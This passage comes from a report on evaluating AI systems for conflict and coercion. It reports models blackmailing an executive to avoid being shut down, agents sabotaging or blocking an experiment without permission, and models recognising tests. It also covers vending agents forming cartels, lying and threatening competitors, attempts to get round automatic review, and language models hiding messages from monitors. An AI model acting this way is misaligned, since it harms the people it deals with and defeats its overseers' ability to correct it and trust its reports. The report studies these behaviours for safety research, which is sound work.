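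The work is at an early stage, and the agenda points to one preliminary example, which can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a way of working, the next steps and a rough standard for what counts as clearly bad. The code is in a private repository that collaborators can ask to join. CLR also wants to test whether simple measures, such as putting material about SPIs in the prompt, improve models' answers.

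A separate benchmark will measure how well models can do research on SPIs. Its planned tasks include:

- finding places where a long document uses a key concept carelessly,
- telling an important objection from one that only sounds good,
- reproducing results that CLR has not published, including finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims,
- turning informal arguments into proofs,
- helping to assess work by people or other models.

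Unpublished results are useful here because the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. For now, CLR intends to keep the benchmark private and not offer it to companies as a training target, partly because better conceptual reasoning could also be used for harm. Taylor had also argued for keeping tests out of training, because a model trained on a test may have learned only to pass it.

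### Would the results hold in a real dispute?

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In scenarios meant to reveal sabotage of safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%, yet it was slightly better at telling tests from real use when asked. A model that doesn't mention a test may therefore still have detected it.

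In a conflict test, this could distort the result in either direction. A model may hold back to appear safe, or it may act more aggressively than it would if people could die, because it detects that the war is imaginary. The second seems more likely in Touchent's test, because the prompt described it as a simulation. Anthropic's agents had what looked like an ordinary programming job, so their behaviour is better evidence of how agents act in such jobs, but not good evidence of how they would act in a dispute between governments. As Taylor acknowledged, nobody can currently simulate the disputes that most worry CLR well enough to check whether a test predicts them.

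Findings about current models may also not apply to later ones. In Anthropic's experiment, a forecast of Mythos 5's behaviour based on Opus 4.6 would have been badly wrong. Payne sees more continuity between older and newer models. An earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas found Google's models ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible, and Payne noticed similar traits in the newer models in his simulated crises. This comparison is informal, and GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline does not fit the pattern well.

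In 2024, Taylor was fairly unsure whether results from the models of the time would transfer to later ones, and expected the work to be more useful for teaching researchers how to measure these tendencies. DiGiovanni is similarly unsure about the new tests. Repeating the tests on each new generation of models would show which tendencies last. Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios, prompts and responses, and Payne has released the code for his simulation, so others can repeat their tests. Tests with many agents take much more computing to repeat. Running a team of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

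## Have such tests changed what developers do?

A test changes a model only if somebody at the company that trains it acts on the result. Five things have to happen, and each can go wrong:

1. Testers find a clear failure. It may turn out to depend on the wording of the prompt, or on a role that the prompt gave the model.
2. The developer accepts that it is a failure. Experts may disagree about what the model should have done, or customers may like what it did.
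3. The developer finds a fix. A poor fix teaches the model to pass the test and changes little else.
4. A retest shows an improvement. The model may simply have recognised the test.
5. The developer keeps checking for the failure before each release. If it stops, a later model may bring the failure back.

The nuclear-crisis games and CLR's tests of commitments are too recent to show much about whether such tests change what developers do. Blackmail by AI agents is a better case, because Anthropic has completed most of the steps from testing for it to changing its own practice, and has published the details.

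### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested models as assistants at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it can threaten to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, all the leading models it tried were surprisingly likely to blackmail him, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran on it.)

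In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes of such behaviour: Anthropic's training had rewarded it by accident, training for other skills had produced it as a side effect, or safety training had never covered this kind of situation. They mostly blame the gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When a scenario gave it access to email and threatened its existence, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training could easily fail to cover negotiations between agents too.

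The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples to find a fix. They then measured how often it misbehaved, averaged across scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Resisting temptations much like those in the test | 15% |
| Resisting them and reasoning about the ethics | about 3% |
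| The same, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour did little until the examples also included good reasons. The advice examples were less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. They still worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with one twenty-eighth of the text, once Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated assessment. Training on near-copies reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in that assessment, so Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it can hide a problem without removing it.

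In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce spite early in training. But the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a weak test of whether the benefits would last.

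### What does the fall in blackmail show?

By 2026 the newest models from two companies had almost stopped blackmailing people in this test. One comparison ran 22 models from nine developers through the scenario 100 times for each set of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, blackmailed in 0–1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94% of runs with the standard instructions, and in 73% when also told not to endanger people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95%. The test had been public since 2025, so publishing a failure is not enough to get every developer to fix it.

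A low score could reflect a real change in the model's disposition, training that closely resembled the test, or recognition of the test.

The resemblance between training and tests matters most for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on scenarios built like its own tests. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of tests, and it acted deceptively only twice. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic didn't train those later models on such scenarios, so that training can't explain their low scores.

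To see how much recognition mattered, Anthropic suppressed internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with tests and fiction. It tried this on several sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5, normal | Sonnet 4.5, suppressed | Older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to Sonnet 4.5's training data | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |

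In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved with or without the suppression. In the scenarios similar to the model's training data, suppressing random features caused no misbehaviour, so the effect probably didn't come from general damage to it. Recognition could therefore account for most of the improvement in one set of scenarios and very little of it in the others.

Anthropic lost confidence in the blackmail suite soon afterwards. It withheld the full results from its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) because the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic still ran the suite, reasoning that a bad result would be worrying even though a good one was no longer very reassuring. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, the company responded to that model's greater test awareness by trying it out internally and building test environments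 that the company believed the model couldn't tell from real use. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

The best evidence for a changed disposition is that training a model to advise people on their dilemmas also changed what it did when it had tools and a motive of its own. The models in those experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it can't have been in their initial training data, though they could have recognized it as artificial. OpenAI's models improved about as much, from 91% for GPT-4.1 to 0% for GPT-5.5, but the reason can't be determined from the scores alone.

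Whatever changed did not make the models reliable in general. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model objected to an AI experiment that its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about zero on blackmail, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. Because the researchers sought out failures and tuned the scenarios to particular models, these figures are a poor guide to how often such failures happen or which model is worst.

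My reading of all this would be too neat if it picked one cause.

The later Claude models are probably less disposed to blackmail people, but nobody can yet say how much of that decline would persist in a situation the models believed was real.

### Why threats between AIs are a harder case

In the blackmail tests, a model threatens a person to protect itself, against the wishes of the people it works for. No developer wants such behavior, and it also occurs outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software library, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected.

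A threat against another AI is often harder to judge. An agent that warns a rival's agent of a lawsuit may be doing what its client asked, and Anthropic's constitution appears to allow that. An agent that commits itself to demanding 60% of a resource may even get it. Testers have to explain why such behaviour was a mistake and not just hard bargaining before a developer will fix it. They can cite the company's published rules if there are any, but Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing for Gemini comparable to Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

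Anthropic also had the advantage of finding the failure itself. Its researchers could examine the training data, try many fixes and apply the best ones to the next model. The groups that study AI conflict had no comparable role. They can't retrain a company's models, so they need someone at the company to act on their results.

### What developers measure before release

The closest thing to a measure of conflict in a system card comes from Vending-Bench, a business simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Models manage vending machines, and in an "Arena" version they compete. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. This fully qualifies as a threat between agents, although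 the model had been told in its prompt that the less profitable agents would be shut down, which encouraged ruthlessness.

Later results show that a good retest of one model doesn't guarantee good behavior in the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies against competitors, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the newer Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it and lied to a supplier about a rival offer. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

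Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects this was because, at its highest setting, the model wrote so much reasoning that it kept having to compress its memory. It did better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. A developer who saw only the earnings could wrongly conclude that a less coercive model must be worse at business.

Andon Labs was the only outside evaluator with its own section in the Mythos Preview card, according to Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with two of the company's members. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 System Card* (2026) also includes Vending-Bench results. This may be a useful precedent for researchers who study conflict, because developers want to know how well their models can run a business, and a test of that can also reveal threats.

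Other measures are less related to conflict than they sound. Anthropic reported fewer "reckless and destructive actions" in Opus 4.8, but these are actions such as deleting someone's files, not reckless commitments. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities it tested, which concerns how well agents work together on a task. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which Claude agents sabotaged each other's programming work, but published it as a research post, not as a release check.

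OpenAI's published measures mostly concern how an agent behaves towards its overseers. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never tried to get round an automatic review, while Sol tried 5% of the time. Fast Company Middle East reports that, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when given a very hard or impossible task. An agent that followed its instructions could do well on all of these measures and still drive a negotiation into a ruinous deadlock.

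Alignment tests influence release decisions more than they did in 2025. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it chose safeguards based on the model's capabilities, not its behavior in the blackmail suite. By Opus 4.8, Anthropic was also rating the overall risk from misalignment, which it judged very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Developers could add a measure of threats or reckless commitments to such a process without a new rule, but they would have to decide what result was bad enough to stop a release.

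### Sharing narrow failures with safety teams

CLR hopes to supply tests of this kind. DiGiovanni proposes telling companies' safety teams about the narrow, unambiguous failures that CLR's tests find, and working with those teams to design fixes. A safety team could accept that such failures are mistakes without first adopting a theory of bargaining.

He keeps to narrow failures partly because he worries that fixing them could have side effects. If a company trains its model on examples of refusing irrevocable demands, the model might learn to look for a fallback, as intended. But it might instead learn to avoid all commitments, or to give in whenever a dispute becomes tense, and rivals who noticed would demand more. The success of Anthropic's advice data makes this worry more credible, because it shows that a fairly small set of conversations can change behaviour in very different situations.

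An unwanted lesson could also spread widely, because copies of a model tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. If a fix made a model too willing to concede, everyone who used it as a negotiator would have the same weakness.

Choosing narrow failures reduces this danger but brings back the problem Anthropic had with its near-copies. A company might train a model on CLR's examples until it passed, without improving its judgement in real disputes. CLR could guard against this by withholding some scenarios and by testing ordinary negotiations before and after the fix, to see whether the model still reaches good deals and rejects bad ones.

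Such retests may need to be large because clear failures may be rare. If a model fails on 0.5% of prompts and a fix lowers that to 0.1%, testers would need roughly 3,000 runs before the fix and 3,000 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

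## How far has AI conflict entered governance reports and diplomacy?

Retesting one company's model covers only part of the problem, because the other side in a dispute may use a rival's model. A developer can test copies of its own agents against each other, as Anthropic did, but it can't find out alone how they will treat a competitor's agents. The companies would have to test their agents together, and a regulator, standards body or funder is better placed to arrange that than a small research charity.

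*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists no company papers whose best fit was multi-agent safety, although senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Researchers who wanted to change this could use a report to give regulators and funders a list of problems to ask about, and to make testing agents together an ordinary expectation rather than one group's special interest.

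### The Multi-Agent Risks report

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, was the main attempt to bring the subject of AI conflict into governance and diplomacy. Lewis Hammond of the Foundation led the work, Jesse Clifton helped to organise it, Caspar Oesterheld was a major contributor and Vincent Conitzer was an adviser. Of the report's 44 authors, seven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. Not every author endorses every claim, but they are a much broader group than the few researchers behind most work on AI conflict.

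Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but don't completely oppose each other.
- Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing.

They define conflict very broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. In Fearon's dispute over 100 units, this includes both a war that leaves each side with 30 and a peaceful split of 50 and 49 that wastes one unit. They acknowledge that others use the word more narrowly.

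The authors' examples include an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, and simulations in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. The authors also discuss coercion, including an AI system that hacks another to limit its resources. They warn that such coercion could become cheaper and harder to detect if AI's ability to attack computer systems improves faster than its ability to defend them.

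The report also lists seven unranked risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only a group of agents has) and multi-agent security. Several match causes of war that Clifton had already described. The report places bargaining under information asymmetries, and its selection pressures include competition that produces undesirable dispositions.

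The ability to commit matters most for AI conflict. The report covers both the deals that agents miss when they can't commit and the extortion and mistaken commitments that become possible when they can, so its suggested remedies have competing aims. Keeping humans in the loop and limiting the power to commit would make rigid demands rarer, while letting agents inspect or simulate one another would make their promises easier to believe. A regulator who adopted only one of these two sets of remedies could make one of the problems worse.

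The report also briefly covers some of CLR's preferred measures. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data or methods to reduce vengefulness and the tendency to treat every dispute as zero-sum. They also allude to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in one sentence, but a reader who didn't already know the theory would probably miss the reference.

The report has less evidence on conflict than on some other topics. Five of its 13 case studies involve conflict: two on war or nuclear deterrence, two on failures to sustain cooperation, and one on market manipulation. None of the three new experiments run for the report was about conflict.

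On evaluation, the central complaint is that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. The authors recommend:

- testing how well models cooperate, and what biases and weaknesses they have,
- testing for dangerous abilities that appear when agents interact,
- running open-ended simulations of many agents,
- checking how well the results match what happens in real use.

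The summary gives manipulation, collusion and overriding safeguards as examples of dangerous abilities. It does not mention threats or reckless commitments, so a tester could add them but would have to get the idea from elsewhere.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also presents the argument that aligned agents can still produce disastrous results together, citing Conitzer and Oesterheld among others. This may be the report's most useful point for government readers, because it explains why certifying each agent separately could miss the danger.

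### Three different problems

Official documents about "multi-agent risk" or "AI and conflict" can refer to any of three problems, which have different causes and need different remedies.

AI agents can cause accidents together even when their goals don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which in their set-up required drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which required them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal, to let the ambulance through, so a shared convention would have solved the problem.

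**States using AI in war.** The conflict is between governments, and AI advises them, speeds up their decisions or controls their weapons. The report describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models played eight nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when peaceful alternatives were available. Remedies include limits on autonomous weapons and rules about who may order an attack.

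In this report, AI conflict means **AI systems failing to bargain peacefully**. The two agents that each demand 60% may be working perfectly, and their owners may be companies with no military forces. A shared convention helps only if both sides accept it, and each side would prefer the convention that favours it.

The problems can overlap. If two governments let AI systems negotiate over a border, the systems' failure to reach a deal could start a war. But as AI improves, Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to solve many cases of miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse because they come from the agents' goals. A government that saw fewer accidents could therefore wrongly conclude that conflict and collusion were also under control.

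### What the international reports took up

All three of the major international documents published since then cite the Multi-Agent Risks report. They differ in how much of it they use.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) drew on an April 2025 conference with participants from 11 countries. Its chapter on building trustworthy systems has one paragraph on interacting agents, in the part about testing. The paragraph gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but not among other self-driving cars. It recommends theory, simulation and field tests, and also that agents learn cooperative skills. It doesn't mention threats, binding demands or failed bargaining.

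The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a much larger official audience. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It treats interacting agents as a reliability problem, alongside invented facts and faulty code. The relevant chapter repeats the list of miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but concentrates on errors that spread from one agent to another and on agents that fail in the same way because they share a base model.

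A table in that chapter lists "miscoordination and conflict" in one row and gives one example, agents that failed to manage shared resources. The example comes from the study of fishing, grazing and pollution. It involves competing interests, but no agent makes a demand, carries out a threat or makes a binding commitment. The next chapter, on loss of control, quotes a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and ruin a user, as an example of misalignment. Neither chapter discusses threats between AI systems.

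Bengio and colleagues also say that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited. That was a fair reason for a report on the state of the science to cover the subject briefly in February 2026. Anthropic's experiment with sabotaging agents, for instance, came later.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed a meeting in May 2026, has the fullest treatment of AI conflict. It keeps the self-driving example and adds a section on interacting agents, which distinguishes teams that serve one user from agents that serve users with different interests. According to the paper, agents built on language models are not currently trained for strategic dealings with competitors. Older research on simpler agents includes methods for achieving cooperation, but nobody has yet carried them over to the leading models.

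Casper and Mindermann also propose institutions for agents, including systems for reputation, mediation and contracts. A mediator could help two agents whose demands clash, and a contract could make a promise believable without either side revealing its code. Of the proposals in the three documents, these come closest to dealing with failed bargaining.

| Document | Main worry about interacting agents | Closest it comes to bargaining |
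|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Miscoordination, conflict and collusion | Extortion, mistaken commitments and incompatible demands |
| Tegmark and colleagues | Unexpected failures when agents meet | Learning cooperative skills |
| Bengio and colleagues | Errors that spread and failures that coincide | Overuse of a shared resource |
| Casper and Mindermann | The same failures, and agents with competing users | Mediation and contracts between agents |

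A search of these documents for "commitment" can turn up promises that people make about AI, rather than commitments made by AI systems. Casper and Mindermann, for example, recommend hardware that would let companies or states prove, without revealing trade secrets, that they are keeping a promise such as an agreement to limit AI use. Such hardware could make rivals' promises easier to trust, but it wouldn't stop an AI system from committing itself to a reckless demand.

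The citations also aren't fully independent of the people who wrote the original report. Conitzer was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Hammond, Allan Dafoe and Chandler Smith, another of the Multi-Agent Risks organisers, were among its informal reviewers. Alan Chan and Adam Gleave, who also co-wrote the original report, contributed to the 2026 Singapore document. Expert reviewers often recommend work they know, so this is a normal way for ideas to spread, but it makes the three citations weaker evidence of wide interest than they appear to be.

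Academic papers show a similar pattern. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls the Multi-Agent Risks report perhaps the most comprehensive review of its subject and repeats its three failure modes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a separate category for multi-agent risks, but its examples are collusion, spreading failures, leaked information and agents working at cross-purposes. Paliskara and colleagues stay closer to the original concern, citing the report when they warn that agents may represent users with competing goals and that the resulting conflict could be catastrophic.

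### Codes, standards and safety institutes

Rules for companies matter more than lists of research priorities. The 2026 Singapore document has a companion report on managing risks from agents, which surveys such rules in several countries. One of its ten principles is "multi-agent stability", for which it cites the Cooperative AI Foundation's report.

The practical advice under this principle is mostly about accidents. Developers should work out how errors spread, build up or occur in several agents at once, and companies that deploy agents should test them together even if each has passed alone. The survey finds a similar emphasis among governments:

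- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation treat threats involving several agents as a separate area of risk in a consultation on agent security.
- Guidance by several countries' cybersecurity agencies stresses unexpected behaviour and failures that spread.
- Singapore's framework for agents warns of unpredictable outcomes and knock-on effects.
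- A Chinese standards committee, TC260, lists "conflict deadlock" next to spreading hallucinations and overloaded resources.

"Conflict deadlock" sounds closest to failed bargaining, though it may only mean that two agents block each other's work. In the American consultation, "threat" means a security risk, such as an attacker taking over an agent, not a coercive demand.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a broader provision. According to Casper and Mindermann, it requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing risks after release. A provider could use that process to look for agents that threaten each other or lock in demands. Whether it does will depend on whether it regards such behaviour as a risk, a view the Multi-Agent Risks report was meant to encourage.

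Britain's AI Security Institute has used Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated testing. Petri has one AI system create realistic situations for another and looks for behaviour such as power-seeking. Testers could presumably use it to set up a negotiation with a rival, but they would have to look for different behaviour.

The 60% example shows how much current controls would miss. The two agents could still clash with complete logs and verified identities, no attacker interfering, and no error passing between them. Caps on how far a failure can spread, which the companion report also recommends, would limit the damage but wouldn't prevent the clash. Another recommended control, software that checks every sensitive action against a written rule, might prevent it if someone knew enough to write a rule forbidding irrevocable demands that have no fallback.

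The companion report, citing the Multi-Agent Risks report, notes that commercial sensitivities make it hard for companies to coordinate tests between their private systems.

### Where the diplomacy fits

Diplomacy in late 2026 dealt mostly with human control of AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China referred in its account to keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that month that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described a further agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

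That agreement is about states using AI in war, but it could also limit commitments to retaliate automatically. A state that hands retaliation to an automated system is like a driver in the game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel, because it can no longer back down. Hammond and colleagues list automated deterrence as both a conflict problem and a commitment problem. Requiring a human decision would give leaders a last chance to back down, but only if "involved" means that a person can stop the attack. The requirement wouldn't cover agents that negotiate over trade, computing power or anything else outside the armed forces.

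Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel is best suited to accidents. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese data centre by mistake, American officials could explain before China retaliated. But Fearon's problem of private information would remain, because a government would have reason to call the damage an accident even if it had ordered an attack. The channel would be more useful if each side could support its explanation with records that the other could check.

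Britain's proposal is broader. In a speech published by his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

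The Compact mainly addresses loss of human control, which differs from all three problems above because agents that obey their owners can still clash. The proposals on disclosure and independent checks are more promising for reducing AI conflict. If companies had to report cases in which their agents sabotaged or threatened others, researchers would have evidence from real use, which they now largely lack. But the negotiators would first have to decide that such cases count as incidents.

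### Did the broad wording help?

On a generous reading, broad wording got conflict between AI systems into documents that would otherwise have left it out. Few governments would have endorsed a paper about AI systems torturing simulated hostages to win concessions, but many already worry about agents that crash markets or spread errors. Under the wider heading, the subject grew from one paragraph in the 2025 Singapore document to a section, a set of proposed institutions and a principle for companies in 2026. Much of the equipment for studying accidents, including shared test environments, agent identities and records of what each agent did, would also be useful for testing how AI systems bargain.

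A less generous reading is that these documents adopted the term "conflict" without the concern behind it. Several list it between miscoordination and collusion, but their examples and remedies are mostly about errors and shared resources. Officials could follow every recommendation on failures that spread between systems and wrongly believe they had dealt with conflict. CLR's more distinctive ideas, such as surrogate goals and fallbacks for incompatible demands, don't appear in the international reports' passages on interacting agents.

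For AI conflict in the narrow sense, the evidence so far better fits the less generous reading. Attention to interacting agents has clearly grown, but little of it covers threats or binding demands. However, saying that the topic was diluted implies that a narrower report would have done better, and there is no good reason to think so. CLR's 2020 agenda focused on conflict, yet four years later company safety research still had almost nothing on interacting agents.

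Researchers could build on the 2026 distinction between agents that share a user and agents whose users compete. A standards body could ask for a test, not required by current advice, in which two agents from different developers negotiate for rival users. Each agent would be able to make binding commitments, and their instructions would be incompatible. A neutral host, such as a national safety institute, could run the test without showing either company the other's model. The results would show whether the agents threaten each other, whether they check each other's commitments, and what they do when their combined demands exceed what is available.

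## How can one tell whether a measure against conflict also strengthens coercion?

A host that lets two agents make binding commitments also lets them make binding threats. Coercive capability, the ability to extract concessions by credibly threatening harm, draws on much the same skills as cooperation. Researchers who improve those skills to prevent conflict may therefore also make extortion easier.

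Suppose an attacker can cause a company a loss of 10 and demands 3 to hold off. The company sees a 20% chance that the attacker would carry out the threat. Refusing costs it 2 on average, so it refuses. A better commitment device then raises that chance to 50%. Refusing now costs 5 on average, so the company pays. In general, it pays when

credibility × harm > demand

which in this case means when credibility is above 30%. The attacker could already have extracted a little under 2 with the old device. The new one raises that limit to 5.

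The same device would help an honest seller just as much. Suppose a buyer has to pay 3 in advance for a delivery worth 10. If the chance of delivery is 20%, the expected value is only 2, so the buyer walks away. If the device raises the chance to 50%, the expected value is 5, so the buyer pays, and both sides gain if delivery costs the seller less than 3. The arithmetic is the same for coercion, so we can't tell whether a device is good or bad from how much credibility it adds.

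More credible threats can also cause more damage. Suppose that one company in five never pays, and that attackers will only make demands of 3. With the old device no company would pay, so no attacker makes the threat. With the new one, four companies pay 3 each, and the fifth refuses and suffers damage averaging 5. The average loss across all five is 3.4, of which 1 is damage that benefits nobody.

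### Skills that serve both purposes

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* goes through the skills that serve both cooperation and coercion. An agent that understands others can find a deal they will accept, but it can also work out which loss they fear most. Communicating in a dispute requires sending messages that others believe and recognising when others are lying, and a good bluffer needs both abilities. The ability to make commitments adds credibility to both promises and threats.

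*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, adds two more skills, sanctioning (punishing agents that break a norm) and opponent shaping (influencing how other agents learn). The Foundation treats nearly every ability to influence others as dual-use. It advises great caution in advancing such abilities before alignment is solved, because they would make a misaligned AI much more dangerous.

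Even a skill that looks harmless can help an extortionist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an AI that can credibly commit to erasing private information, which people can't do with their own memories. This would let rivals share secrets during a negotiation, but it would also help a blackmailer who had stolen secrets. Suppose a blackmailed company has a 50% chance of losing 10 from a leak if it refuses to pay, and a 25% chance if it pays. Paying 3 would lower its expected loss from a leak by only 2.5, so it refuses. If the blackmailer can prove that payment leads to deletion, paying lowers that expected loss by 5, so the company pays.

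Developers can't solve this by removing every coercive ability, because cooperation often depends on some coercion. For example, two firms can trust a contract partly because each has accepted that a court will punish it if it breaks the terms.

### Outsiders and overseers

Cooperation can also harm people who aren't part of it, even if nobody makes a threat. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that this raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms appear to have learned to keep prices high at customers' expense.

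AIs might also collude against the people who oversee them. Several safety methods rely on one AI checking another's work, so they could fail if the two colluded for mutual benefit. Motwani and colleagues showed that language models can hide messages in ordinary text even when an equally capable model monitors the text, and that stronger models do this better. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduces a benchmark meant to spur progress in cooperative abilities, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to build those abilities without also enabling such collusion.

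A reader raised the same worry in a comment on *Cooperative AI*, an introduction to the field by a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member. The author replied that the Foundation's current call for grant applications prioritized detecting and preventing collusion. But the Foundation also teaches that there is no clear technical line between collusion and cooperation. Testing whether two agents work well together therefore can't establish whether we should want them to, because that depends on who is left out.

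### Differential progress

The usual answer to these problems is differential progress: advancing what helps cooperation faster than what helps coercion. The Foundation's course compares this to inventing seat belts before fast cars. In *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Clifton and Martin (2022) argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use.

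*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* tentatively suggests some measures that may favour cooperation over coercion. Cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, may do so because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Trusted mediators, norms against lying and hardware that verifies observations may help honest agents more than deceivers. Commitments that several parties make together, such as contracts, may be safer than those one party makes alone.

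There is also a case for worrying less. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* puts forward the hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good overall, and gives three arguments for it:

- Cooperation benefits those who cooperate by definition, and harm to outsiders is only a side effect.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train hard stay evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up.
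- Large cooperative groups have historically done better than small parasitic ones, from multicellular organisms to states.

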